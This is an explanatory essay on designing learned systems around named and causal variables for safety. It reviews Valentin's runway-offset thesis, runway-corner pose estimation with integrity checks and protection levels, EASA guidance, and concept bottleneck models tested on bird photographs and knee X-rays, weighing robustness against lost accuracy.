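# Named and causal variables as a safety design for learned systems: the argument, the evidence and the cost in accuracy

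## Inherently safe design and the failures it is meant to prevent

Inherently safe design means building a system without a hazard, instead of adding guards to catch the hazard at run time. The idea comes from chemical engineering in the 1970s. Since 2016 researchers have tried to apply it to machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from example data rather than from rules written by hand.

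One proposal of this kind is for a learned system to first compute a few quantities with a known meaning, such as an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline in metres, and then derive its output only from those quantities. Supporters expect this design to fail less often than a network that goes straight from camera image to answer, and its faults to be easier for people to find and repair. It will probably be less accurate, because the system discards everything in the image that the chosen quantities leave out.

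### Kletz and the chemical plants

In 1974 a leak of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, caused an explosion at a chemical plant near Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. The main cause was a badly engineered bypass. But Murphy and Ackroyd point out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the same leak would have done much less harm if the plant had held less cyclohexane, kept it below its boiling point, or placed its control room further away.

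Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, turned this kind of observation into a rule, which he summarized in a 1977 lecture as "what you don't have can't leak." In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he illustrated the rule with fire protection. A water spray is active protection because someone or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Insulation is passive protection because it needs no switching on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Replacing a flammable material with a non-flammable one removes the possibility of fire. The advantage is greatest against faults that nobody foresaw, because a small stock of cyclohexane, for example, limits the damage from a leak whatever its cause.

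Kletz did not promise complete safety, and some of the substitutions have drawbacks. Plants that purify helium pass it over a bed of very cold carbon, which can take up stray oxygen and explode. Silica gel cannot burn, but it is less efficient. In a primer for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Dennis Hendershot added that a process is only ever inherently safer with respect to a particular hazard, and that reducing one hazard can increase another. Some hazards cannot be removed because the dangerous property is also the useful one, as with the flammability of petrol. Learned systems have a similar problem, since the pattern that makes a model fragile is often the one that made it accurate.

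### The move to machine learning

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, began from a definition: safety is the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is an expected cost, which engineers can calculate when they know how likely each outcome is. Epistemic uncertainty is their situation when they lack those probabilities. Ordinary training deals only with risk. It picks the function h that makes the average loss over m training examples as small as possible,

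(1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L measures how far the prediction h(xᵢ) lies from the right answer yᵢ. A low average is weak evidence about inputs that come from a different source, or from a region that the training set hardly covers.

In Varshney's example of inherently safe design, airship builders leave out hydrogen instead of adding apparatus to keep it from igniting. In a learned model, the corresponding hazard is a quirk of the training data that will be absent in use. Varshney proposed two related ways to keep such quirks out of the model. Designers can insist on models that people can read, so that someone can notice the quirk and remove it, or they can exclude input features that have no causal relation to the outcome. Varshney conceded that accuracy may fall when the test data resemble the training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) later added, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*,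 that explaining a black-box model after training does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) draws the boundary differently. It reviews 300 papers and sorts the techniques under three strategies. Inherently safe design covers models that are free of error in their intended domain, or that engineers can verify to be so. Robustness training aims to improve a model's performance under difficult conditions, for instance by training it on deliberately altered inputs. Run-time error detection, the counterpart of Kletz's water spray, adds monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs and doubtful predictions. This definition of inherent safety is looser than Varshney's in that it includes tools that explain a finished network from outside. It is also much stricter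 because it requires freedom from error, which Mohseni, Yu and colleagues call an open problem for high-dimensional inputs such as images, where verification is computationally intractable in general.

They also note that shallow or linear models of a few sensor readings avoid this difficulty, which explains much of the appeal of named variables. If a network reduces an image to two or three numbers, engineers can use ordinary methods to check what happens to those numbers afterwards, but the step from image to numbers is still as hard to verify as before.

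Researchers have been slow to adopt the idea. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) treated inherently safe AI as a distant goal and focused instead on safety margins and safe ways to fail. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), AI researchers and developers still give too little attention to eliminating hazards through design.

### End-to-end models and how they fail

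An end-to-end model is a network trained to map inputs directly to outputs, with no requirement that the steps in between mean anything. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes the inside of a neural network as a large number of unstructured intermediate computations, often millions, linked by simple functions. An inspector who wants to know whether the network has captured a known regularity of the world has no variable to look at.

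Such a network can rely on a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the model. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2024) gives the example of photographs in which dogs mostly appear on grass. A network can label those photographs well by detecting the grass, and the average loss does not penalize it for doing so.

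Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. If x is the input and y is the label, their joint distribution differs between the two, p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y). *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) cites a detector for diabetic eye disease whose accuracy depended on socio-economic conditions in the Thai clinics that used it.

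An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another.

These failures overlap. A shift exposes a shortcut when, for example, a model that recognizes dogs by the grass around them is given pictures of dogs on snow. An attacker deliberately creates the most damaging shift within reach. But a model can also fail under a shift without having learned any shortcut. Varshney observed that where training examples are sparse, the learned function reflects the designers' choice of model more than it reflects the world. Excluding non-causal features does not fix that. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) still describes performance that degrades rapidly outside the training conditions.

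### Names, factors and causes

The proposed remedy depends on three ideas that are easy to confuse. A semantic variable is a quantity inside a model with a meaning that a person can name and check. In a disentangled representation, each part of the model's internal encoding tracks only one factor of variation in the data. A causal variable belongs to a model of cause and effect, so setting it by hand has predictable effects.

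The average brightness of a picture is a semantic variable, because anyone can name it and measure it. It is a poor causal variable, because "make the picture brighter" does not specify how. The photographer could switch on a lamp, find a white dog or move the whole scene onto snow, and each choice would affect the rest of the picture differently.

The lamp is a causal variable, because switching it on changes the shadows in a predictable way. But it is not a cause of the label, because a person would label the picture "dog" with the lamp on or off. Removing the grass would not change the label either. Requiring a model to use causal variables therefore does not exclude the shortcut. Its output has to depend on causes of the label. Researchers call the factors that the output should depend on "content" and the factors it should ignore "style".

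A network can compress thousands of such photographs into ten numbers without using labels. The seventh number might vary only with the height of the camera. It is then disentangled, but it has no name until a person works out what it represents. By contrast, Wang and Jordan describe a single dimension that mixes the animal's fur with the background lighting, which makes it hard to interpret.

Much of the work on disentanglement looks for statistically independent factors. Schölkopf and colleagues treat independence as a special case in which no factor causes another. They consider it often undesirable, since a fork and a knife tend to appear together but are still two things. Wang and Jordan require only that disentangled features do not cause one another, so the features may be correlated. This difference matters for shortcuts because, as long as dogs and grass appear together in the training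 set, a code with statistically independent parts cannot represent the dog in one part and the grass in another.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that state what produces what. Each variable gets one,

hᵢ = fᵢ(parents of hᵢ, noiseᵢ).

The parents of hᵢ are the variables that cause it directly, fᵢ is a fixed function, and the noise stands for everything unexplained. The noise terms are independent, and the arrows from causes to effects never form a loop. The function and its noise together make up the mechanism for hᵢ. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation, in the simplest case with a constant, and leaving all the other equations unchanged.

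Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the use of this with weather stations. Altitude A affects average annual temperature T, and temperature does not affect altitude. Arithmetic allows two ways of splitting up their joint distribution:

P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T | A) = P(T) · P(A | T).

Suppose we train a model on data from Austrian weather stations and use it in Switzerland. The distribution of station altitudes, P(A), is different there. The physics that makes high places cold is the same, so the distribution of temperature given altitude, P(T | A), should change little. But P(A | T) changes with P(A), because Bayes' rule gives P(A | T) = P(T | A) · P(A) / P(T). A model that predicts temperature from altitude should therefore still work in Switzerland, while one that predicts altitude from temperature may need new training data.

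The principle of independent causal mechanisms generalises the example. It holds that changing one mechanism in a system leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one does not help in guessing the others. The variables can still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are. From this principle, Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that a small change in a distribution usually comes from a change in a few mechanisms rather than all of them at once. The change is sparse only in the right variables, though, since moving one lamp can alter every pixel in an image.

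### Why causal structure might make models robust

Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that a model whose inner workings follow the causal structure of its subject should hold up better under distribution shift than a model that fits correlations, and perhaps better under attack as well. They reason that the data in use differ from the training data because an intervention has changed a few of the mechanisms that generate the data, and that a predictor that relies on the unchanged mechanisms stays valid.

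Credit scoring is a clear example of the failure that inherently safe design is meant to prevent. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from an applicant's current debt and address. Applicants who want a better score can pay off debt or move to a richer neighbourhood. Paying off debt probably improves the chance of repayment, but moving probably doesn't. A score that uses the address therefore becomes less accurate once people respond to it, while a score that uses only causal features should be harder to game.

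The expectation is weaker for adversarial examples. It applies where a classifier predicts effects from causes and so approximates a real mechanism. A mechanism by definition holds under every intervention the model allows, so attacks should be harder to find. However, the paper acknowledges in a footnote that an attacker may exploit errors in the learned approximation. It uses the word "hypothesize" for its claim about attacks and "speculate" for its claim about robustness.

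The direction of prediction is a problem for systems that work from images. A scene produces its image, so a network that infers the scene from the image is predicting a cause from its effect, as in predicting altitude from temperature. This does little harm when the image nearly determines the quantity being predicted, because the prior probabilities then hardly matter. They do matter in fog or at night, and a network that learned them in one place will still apply them in another.

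An alternative is to train one huge model on data varied enough for it to learn the mechanisms unaided. Schölkopf and colleagues grant that bigger models and datasets often do well on benchmarks for unfamiliar data. But they argue that nobody can test in advance whether the training data were varied enough, and that if they were not, the error on an unseen shift can be arbitrarily large. This argument concerns the worst case. It does not establish how often the worst case occurs, or whether the causal models people can build do any better, given that those models also rest on assumptions that may be false.

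Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, including Schölkopf (2026), restate the case in *Position* and extend it to large language models. Their simulation gives it mixed support. They generated artificial patient records from several hospitals, compared methods of predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days of discharge, and kept one hospital out of the training data. A model with access to the full causal graph, which dropped the variables that the graph showed to be non-causal or unfair, did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. But a method with only partial causal knowledge did better on the unseen hospital, most likely because it trained across several hospitals. The simulation is a single synthetic example, chosen for its clarity, so it cannot establish how general the result is.

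## The full argument, worked out for an aircraft on a runway

In a 2022 ETH Zurich thesis, put online in 2024, Valentin also started from causal models. No known method can recover a causal model's variables and arrows from pixels, so for camera images Valentin settled for a weaker kind of structure, built on disentangled variables. The thesis covers the whole argument for named variables, with a running example small enough to follow by hand.

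An aircraft on a runway has one forward-facing camera. From a single image, the system has to estimate the aircraft's lateral offset from the centreline and its yaw, which is the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. It has to work for offsets of up to 10 metres to either side and yaw of up to 15 degrees either way. Beyond those limits it may give no estimate, but it has to detect that it is beyond them. The offset and yaw are the content, and the style is everything else that affects the image, such as the time of day, the choice of runway, and objects that nobody listed in advance.

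### The five assumptions

Valentin restricts the problem with five assumptions.

1. A hidden process generates every image x from a short list of semantic variables v, which consists of content v_c and style v_s. In symbols, x = g*(v). The process is partly random, so one combination of offset, yaw, runway and hour can produce any number of pictures that differ in the texture of the grass or the noise in the pixels.
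2. The content variables are statistically independent of one another. Knowing the yaw does not help anyone guess the offset.
3. The content is independent of the style, p(v_c | v_s) = p(v_c). Knowing the runway or the hour does not help anyone guess the offset either.
4. The designers know the operating range, and their training images cover all of it evenly, from −10 to 10 metres and from −15 to 15 degrees. New styles may still turn up in use. The system must then get the content right anyway or reject the image.
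5. Each image has one correct answer. A picture of two adjacent runways breaks this assumption, because the offset could refer to either of them.

Designers who render their training images in a simulator can make the variables independent by drawing offset, yaw, runway and hour separately at random. In recordings of real flights, the variables would probably not be independent. An aircraft that has drifted to the left tends to point back to the right, because the pilot is correcting. Where a runway has a regular crosswind, knowing the runway may help predict the yaw. A footnote in the thesis allows some content variables to depend on each other, which covers the drifting aircraft. Valentin doesn't allow for dependence between content and style, so the crosswind remains a problem.

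### From image to offset

The proposed model has three parts. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, called a code, with separate slots for content and style. A decoder uses the code to approximate the original image. A head computes the offset and yaw from the content slots alone.

The encoder and decoder train together to redraw images, so the code must capture whatever varies between them. The head never reads the style slots, but they can hold information about the runway and the time of day, which keeps it out of the content slots. A theorem shows that the factors can't be sorted correctly from unlabelled images alone, so training uses pairs of images that agree in one content variable and differ in the rest. Valentin's recipe builds those pairs from images with annotated content. The model therefore "needs no labels" only in the sense that it isn't given the annotated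 values during training.

The head has nothing to learn. Training pushes the values in each content slot z towards a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true offsets in the training set spread evenly between a = −10 and b = 10 metres. So the head converts the slot's value into a percentile and stretches the percentiles over the operating range:

y = Φ(z) · (b − a) + a,

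where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z. A slot value of 0 is at the 50th percentile and gives an offset of 0 metres. A value of 1 is at the 84th percentile and gives 0.84 × 20 − 10 = 6.8 metres. Nothing in the training decides whether larger values mean left or right, and one additional annotated pair settles that.

This calculation depends heavily on the offsets being evenly spread. Suppose most training images show the aircraft near the centreline and only 16% show it more than 3 metres to the right. An aircraft 3 metres to the right is then at the 84th percentile, and the head outputs 6.8 metres. A head trained on labelled offsets would not have this error.

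In addition to the model's structure, Valentin uses a run-time guard to reject images that the model cannot handle. The guard uses about five encoders instead of one, each with a different activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers) in one of its layers. Their predictions should be similar for familiar images and differ for unfamiliar ones. For each variable, the system takes the median prediction, pools the predictions of all the encoders, and rejects the image if more than 15% of the pooled probability lies more than two standard deviations from the median. If the predictions were identical, the figure would be about 5%. Valentin chose the 15% threshold by reasoning, without data.

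The structure is not meant to defend against deliberate attack. Against such attacks, Valentin recommends keeping the model's internals and training data away from attackers, because formal guarantees covered only tiny changes to small images and took too much computation for most vision tasks.

### Two stages and four claims

The design splits the prediction into two stages,

p(y | x) = p(y | v) · p(v | x).

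The encoder gives p(v | x), the probability of the semantic variables' values given the image. The head gives p(y | v), the probability of the output given those values. Strictly speaking, the right-hand side needs a sum over all possible values of v. The equation also requires conditional independence, meaning that once we know v, the image gives no further information about the output, so p(y | v, x) = p(y | v).

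On the runway this is true by definition, because the output is the offset and yaw, which are part of v. It would be false for a system that used only the offset and yaw to decide whether to abort a landing, since the picture might also show water on the tarmac. The designers would have to add a variable for the water or accept less accurate decisions.

For the design to deliver what its supporters expect, four claims have to be true.

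| Claim | What it means | Where it appears in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The network can compute the semantic variables reliably from the input | The encoder, and the condition that distances between codes reflect distances between true values |
| Exclusion | The computed variables carry nothing except their meaning, so shortcuts cannot pass through them | The condition that the content code holds no information about style, with a regression test to check it |
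| Stability | The relation between the variables and the output holds when conditions change | The split into two stages, and the simple head |
| Repair | Named variables let people find a fault, correct it and check the correction | The opening argument about redeployment after a failure, and an item in the outline on transparency that no section develops |

Valentin's main conclusion depends on only two conditions, recovery and exclusion. If the content code meets both, Valentin writes, "it is very unlikely for the model to rely on spurious correlations".

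I expect less than that, because independence between content and style already removes the most obvious shortcuts. If no style factor predicts the offset in the training images, using style would do little to improve an end-to-end network's predictions on those images. If some style factor does predict the offset, as the crosswind runway predicts the yaw, the assumptions are false and the argument does not apply.

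The encoder can also learn a shortcut. If one of the training runways has a hangar beside it, the hangar shifts left in the image as the aircraft moves right, so the encoder can compute the offset from the hangar's position. The resulting code is correct and contains only the offset, so it satisfies both of Valentin's conditions, but the encoder fails on a runway without a hangar. Engineers could discover this fault by testing on runways outside the training set, but the same test would also reveal it in an end-to-end network.

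The runway example is a weak illustration of stability, because a 3-metre offset means the same thing at any airport. The claim about stability matters more when the output is a different kind of quantity from the variables, such as a steering command, which ought to change when the tarmac is icy. Ullrich and colleagues point out that, in practice, some relevant variables, including hidden common causes, may be unknown.

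On repair, Valentin argues that after a failure, operators must understand the cause and be able to prevent a repeat before they put the system back into service. Named variables make the fault easier to locate, because investigators who know where the aircraft was can compare its true offset with the estimate. In the runway example, though, the head only rescales the encoder's numbers, so almost every error will be an encoder error. Knowing that the encoder was wrong by 4 metres does not explain what caused the error.

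### Testing the codes

Valentin proposes to check the codes with linear regression. To find out whether each content variable has its own slot, an engineer takes images with known offsets and fits a linear formula that predicts the offset from all the content slots. Each slot receives a coefficient β, and the t-statistic

t = β / (standard error of β)

measures how far that coefficient lies from zero compared with the uncertainty in estimating it. The model passes if exactly one slot is significant, for instance at the 5% level, and if no slot serves two variables. The test for exclusion works the other way round. The engineer tries to predict each labelled style factor, such as the time of day, from the content slots, and the model passes if none of them is significant.

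The relation between a slot and its offset follows the curve Φ, but a straight line accounts for about 95% of the variance, which is good enough. A line is much less suitable for detecting style. Suppose the encoder places the aircraft half a metre too far to the right at dawn and dusk, but places it correctly at noon. Early and late hours shift the slot in the same direction, so the best straight line between slot and hour is flat, and the model passes the test despite its errors at dawn and dusk.

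The exclusion test also needs labels for the style factors. Valentin's definition of style includes factors that nobody knows about, and an engineer cannot run a regression on lens dirt that nobody recorded.

Significance also depends on the number of images, as well as the strength of the link. For a weak correlation r in n images, t is roughly r√n, and the 5% threshold is about 2. A correlation of 0.01, which accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variance, gives t = 1 with 10,000 images and t = 10 with a million, so a model with this trivial flaw passes on the smaller set and fails on the larger one. With only 100 images, even a correlation of 0.15 passes, because t is 1.5. Two content slots and twenty style factors make 40 comparisons, so at the 5% level a perfect model will still produce about two false alarms by chance.

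In a footnote on the tests of whether the model's stated uncertainty is right, Valentin warns that statistical tests break down when the sample is large and the distribution is not exactly the ideal one. For this reason, those tests allow a 10% margin of error, but the tests on the codes allow none. A limit in metres would be more useful. Engineers could change the lighting in a simulator, keep the aircraft in the same position, and measure how far the estimated offset moves.

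None of this had happened by the end of the thesis. Valentin designed the model and wrote code for the tests, but acknowledges in the conclusion that there is no empirical evidence yet of the model's accuracy or its performance on the tests. The thesis therefore gives reasons for the four claims but no measurements to test them, and no figure for how much the structure would reduce accuracy.

### Runway corners in place of codes

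Valentin's later work at Stanford kept the idea of named variables but dropped most of the earlier method, including the decoder and the code for style. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) used standard supervised learning, with labelled corners, to train a network to find the four corners of the runway in images of the landing approach. A separate solver then uses the corners' real-world coordinates and the camera's properties to estimate the position and orientation of the aircraft from which the corners would appear where the network found them.

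A runway corner's location in the image is a semantic variable that anyone can check by looking at the picture. The background can affect the aircraft's estimated position only by shifting the network's estimate of a corner's location or changing the uncertainty the network outputs for that estimate. Perspective geometry then gives the aircraft's position from the corners, and because this geometry is the same at every airport, it is a much firmer basis for stability than a learned relation.

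The researchers used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from a public dataset called LARD, first cropping each one around the runway. With their output layer, three standard networks located the runway's corners with mean errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels with a conventional output layer. Both versions predict corners, so the comparison is evidence that the new output layer is better, but it doesn't test the use of named variables. The researchers did not train an end-to-end network to predict the aircraft's position directly, so any loss of accuracy from using named variables is unknown here too. They also split the images at random, so the validation images resemble the training images, and they write that the system needs further study on real-world images.

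Named variables make a useful check possible. A satellite navigation receiver can detect a faulty satellite by comparing its measurements with one another, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Valentin and colleagues adapted this method to runway corners. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. The system uses the estimated position and orientation to project the real corners back into the image, then measures how far they land from the network's predictions, relative to the predicted uncertainty. If the total discrepancy is too large, no position and orientation of the aircraft fits the predicted corners, and at least one of them is probably wrong.

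In one example the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers artificially reproduced this error across the validation set, and the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. But the check depends on the predicted corner positions being inconsistent with each other. If the network moves all four corners slightly to the left, the picture looks much as it would if the aircraft had turned slightly to the right, and the check may miss the error. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check performs worse as the errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors. This is a serious limitation under distribution shift, since fog or an unfamiliar kind of runway could easily affect all the corners at once.

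A passed check does not tell the pilot how large the remaining error might be. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, worked out a bound for it. A protection level is a limit on the error that holds with a stated probability even if there is a fault that the check has missed. If it exceeds the largest error that the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable. For each component of position or orientation,

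PL = g · λ + k · σ.

Here σ is the ordinary uncertainty of the estimate, and k depends on how much risk the operator allows. The value λ is the size of the largest fault the check could plausibly miss, and g converts λ into an error in position or orientation, assuming the worst possible fault.

These bounds were calculated for a simulated runway 50 metres wide, with artificial noise of one pixel and an allowed risk of one in 100,000. With only the four corners, the bounds on sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 metres, while the edge of the runway is only 25 metres from the centreline. The bound on yaw stayed above 4 degrees. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the bounds at a distance of 2 kilometres fell to about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height. At 1 kilometre, adding points along the runway edges to raise the total from 4 to 30 cut the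 bound on distance along the runway from over 400 metres to below 26.

The simulation did not include a neural network. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each corner fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000, because there are no records of network faults as there are of satellite faults. They leave measuring the real rate to future work, so for now the reliability of the bounds depends on this assumption.

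Other researchers have built similar systems. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes one that also locates runway corners, attaches an uncertainty to each and calculates the aircraft's position geometrically. Its uncertainty estimates were more reliable on landing images, where the scene varies less and fewer objects block the view.

### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for AI. It published guidance on systems that assist or cooperate with people in March 2024, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a version of the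 guidance expanded to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of aviation authorities in September. Applicants should define what the system is for and where it may operate, show that their data are representative, and test its performance under normal and abnormal conditions. After deployment they should watch for drift in the data and declining performance. Users need enough explanation to understand the outputs and their limits, and a realistic way to override the system. The amount of evidence should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A display that shows a pilot the estimated offset would presumably need less evidence than a system that lands the aircraft unaided.

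None of these requirements calls for named variables. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed rules as technology-independent, so an end-to-end network could in principle qualify if its developers had enough evidence. Named variables would make some of that evidence easier to collect, because engineers can set a tolerance in pixels or metres and check it separately for each runway. But EASA also holds that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training, and this also applies to a network that finds corners. Its developers would still have to establish how often it misplaces a corner and under what conditions it misplaces several at once.

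## Predicting through named concepts on bird photographs and knee X-rays

Valentin's thesis contained no measurements, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) had already measured the accuracy of a closely related design. The paper gave that name to networks that first predict a layer of named concepts, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and then compute their output from that layer alone. Researchers had built such systems for faces and animals by 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could be turned into a bottleneck model simply by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for each unit that differed from its concept. They also trained end-to-end versions on the same data, so comparing the two gives a direct estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using the bottleneck.

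### Two maps and three ways to train them

The model consists of two functions, ŷ = f(g(x)). The function g maps the image x to k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and f maps those values to the prediction ŷ. Training requires the true concepts c and the label y for each image, but once trained, the model needs only the image to make a prediction.

Let L_C measure the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the final prediction. There are three ways to train the pair, with every sum running over the training examples:

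- Independent training fits g to minimize Σ L_C(g(x), c) and separately fits f to minimize Σ L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to its outputs by minimizing Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)].

λ sets the weight given to concept errors in training. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary end-to-end network with one narrow layer, and as λ grows the result approaches that of sequential training.

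Suppose g often mistakes dark grey wings for black ones. With independent training, f is trained only on correct concept values, so it relies too heavily on "black wing". With sequential training, f can learn to give that concept less weight. Joint training can also change g, so that the "black wing" unit responds to whatever helps identify the species. This makes the model more accurate but also makes leakage more likely, where a concept's score carries information that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

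### Birds and knees

The bird task is to identify which of 200 species appears in a photograph. The CUB dataset has 11,788 photographs, and the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing colour and beak shape. Only one crowdworker had annotated each photograph, and the annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. The labels therefore describe the species, and some are wrong for the individual photograph.

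The knee task is to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. It uses 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, and no patient appears in both the training and test sets. The concepts are ten findings that radiologists recorded and that are used to decide the grade, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The radiologists checked for most of these findings only in patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point in the study, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. A non-zero bone spur score therefore shows that the patient had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, which probably makes the findings look more informative than they would be in a clinic.

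| Model | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| End-to-end, also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, but on the bird photographs it lowered it by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods.

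The network in the last row of the table is a fairer comparison because it had the same concept labels as the bottleneck models but did not have to predict through them. Against this network, the joint bottleneck's loss of accuracy on birds rises to 3.7 points, and its advantage on knees shrinks to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs. Most of the apparent benefit on knees therefore came from the additional labels. With those labels, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the knee dataset to match the ordinary end-to-end network.

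The results also bear on the recovery claim. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 10% for a model that always answered "absent", since only about one attribute in ten is present. At an error rate of 3.4%, a model still gets almost four of the 112 attributes wrong per photograph.

### Switching the backgrounds

To test whether the bottleneck stops the model from relying on shortcuts, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training set, each species had its own kind of background, so every black-billed cuckoo appeared on a forest path. In the test set, they shuffled the backgrounds, so a cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop.

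The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds. The joint and independent bottlenecks misidentified 48.2%, and the sequential one 49.6%. The bottlenecks did substantially better under a severe shift, but still got about half the birds wrong. Their concept error rate was about 7%, roughly twice the rate on the original photographs.

Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to species sharing attributes. Birds with black wings appear against many backgrounds, so no single background is a good sign of black wings. This makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not rule it out. Each kind of place still identifies one species in the training set, and each species has one fixed set of attribute labels, so a network could in principle predict all 112 attributes from the background alone. The exclusion claim is therefore false for this design. Koh and colleagues also warn against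 expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

The experiment does not test stability, because a cuckoo has the same attributes in a coffee shop as in a forest. Stability would be a problem for a concept that is only correlated with the label. In one of the paper's examples, swelling is strongly correlated with arthritis but does not cause it. A bottleneck model that uses swelling as a concept can predict well as long as the correlation holds. If swelling had other common causes at another hospital, f would make mistakes there even with every concept correct.

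### Correcting concepts by hand

Concept correction means replacing a predicted concept with its true value at test time and then recomputing the output. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can set the bone spur value to zero. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by taking the true values from the dataset.

On the knee X-rays, correcting just two of the ten findings reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers corrected the findings in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. After all ten corrections, the independent model was the most accurate, because its f was trained on true concepts. In one joint model that gave the concepts very little weight, correcting the findings slightly increased the error.

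On the birds, accuracy also improved substantially, but only after the researchers had corrected several groups of attributes (all the wing colours, for example, formed one group). They chose the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Correcting the sequential and joint bird models was also harder because f receives an unbounded score for each attribute instead of a yes or no, and there is no obvious "true" score. The researchers substituted a very low or very high score from the training set. Correction helped more in a joint model that passed probabilities to f, but that model's error without correction was 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

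The bird results are optimistic, as the paper acknowledges, because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike. The "true" values used for corrections were the majority labels for the correct species, so each correction gave the model information derived from the answer.

These experiments support part of the repair claim. People can find a wrong value and correct it, and the prediction usually improves. But a correction repairs only one prediction, because the function g stays the same and will make the same mistake on the next similar image. Koh and colleagues left open how a model might learn from these corrections.

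### Why a bottleneck can cost accuracy

The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The predicted concepts Ĉ are computed from the image X, so they cannot tell us anything about the label Y that the image does not. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; Ĉ) ≤ I(Y; X).

The same inequality applies to every layer of an end-to-end network, but training lets that network keep whatever helps to predict the label, while a bottleneck model has to keep the listed concepts. If the list omits something useful that the image shows, Ĉ holds less information than X, and no choice of f can recover what is missing.

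Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow are similar North American birds. For an experiment on human decisions, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) selected six attributes that distinguish them in the CUB labels, including a yellow eyebrow and a striped chest. Suppose a designer leaves out these six and every other attribute on which the two species differ, the species are equally common, and an expert can always tell them apart from the photograph. The image then provides one bit of information about the species, and the concepts provide none. Because f receives the same values for both birds, it can do no better than 50% accuracy. Correcting the concepts does not help, because their values are already right.

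Now the designer adds "yellow chest", and the network predicts it for 90% of Le Conte's sparrows and 10% of Savannah sparrows. The best achievable accuracy rises to 90%, and the concepts provide about 0.53 bits of information about the species. Among 200 equally common species, one pair that the concepts can't distinguish would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point, because the pair makes up 1% of the photographs and the model guesses half of them correctly. Ten such pairs would lower it by five points.

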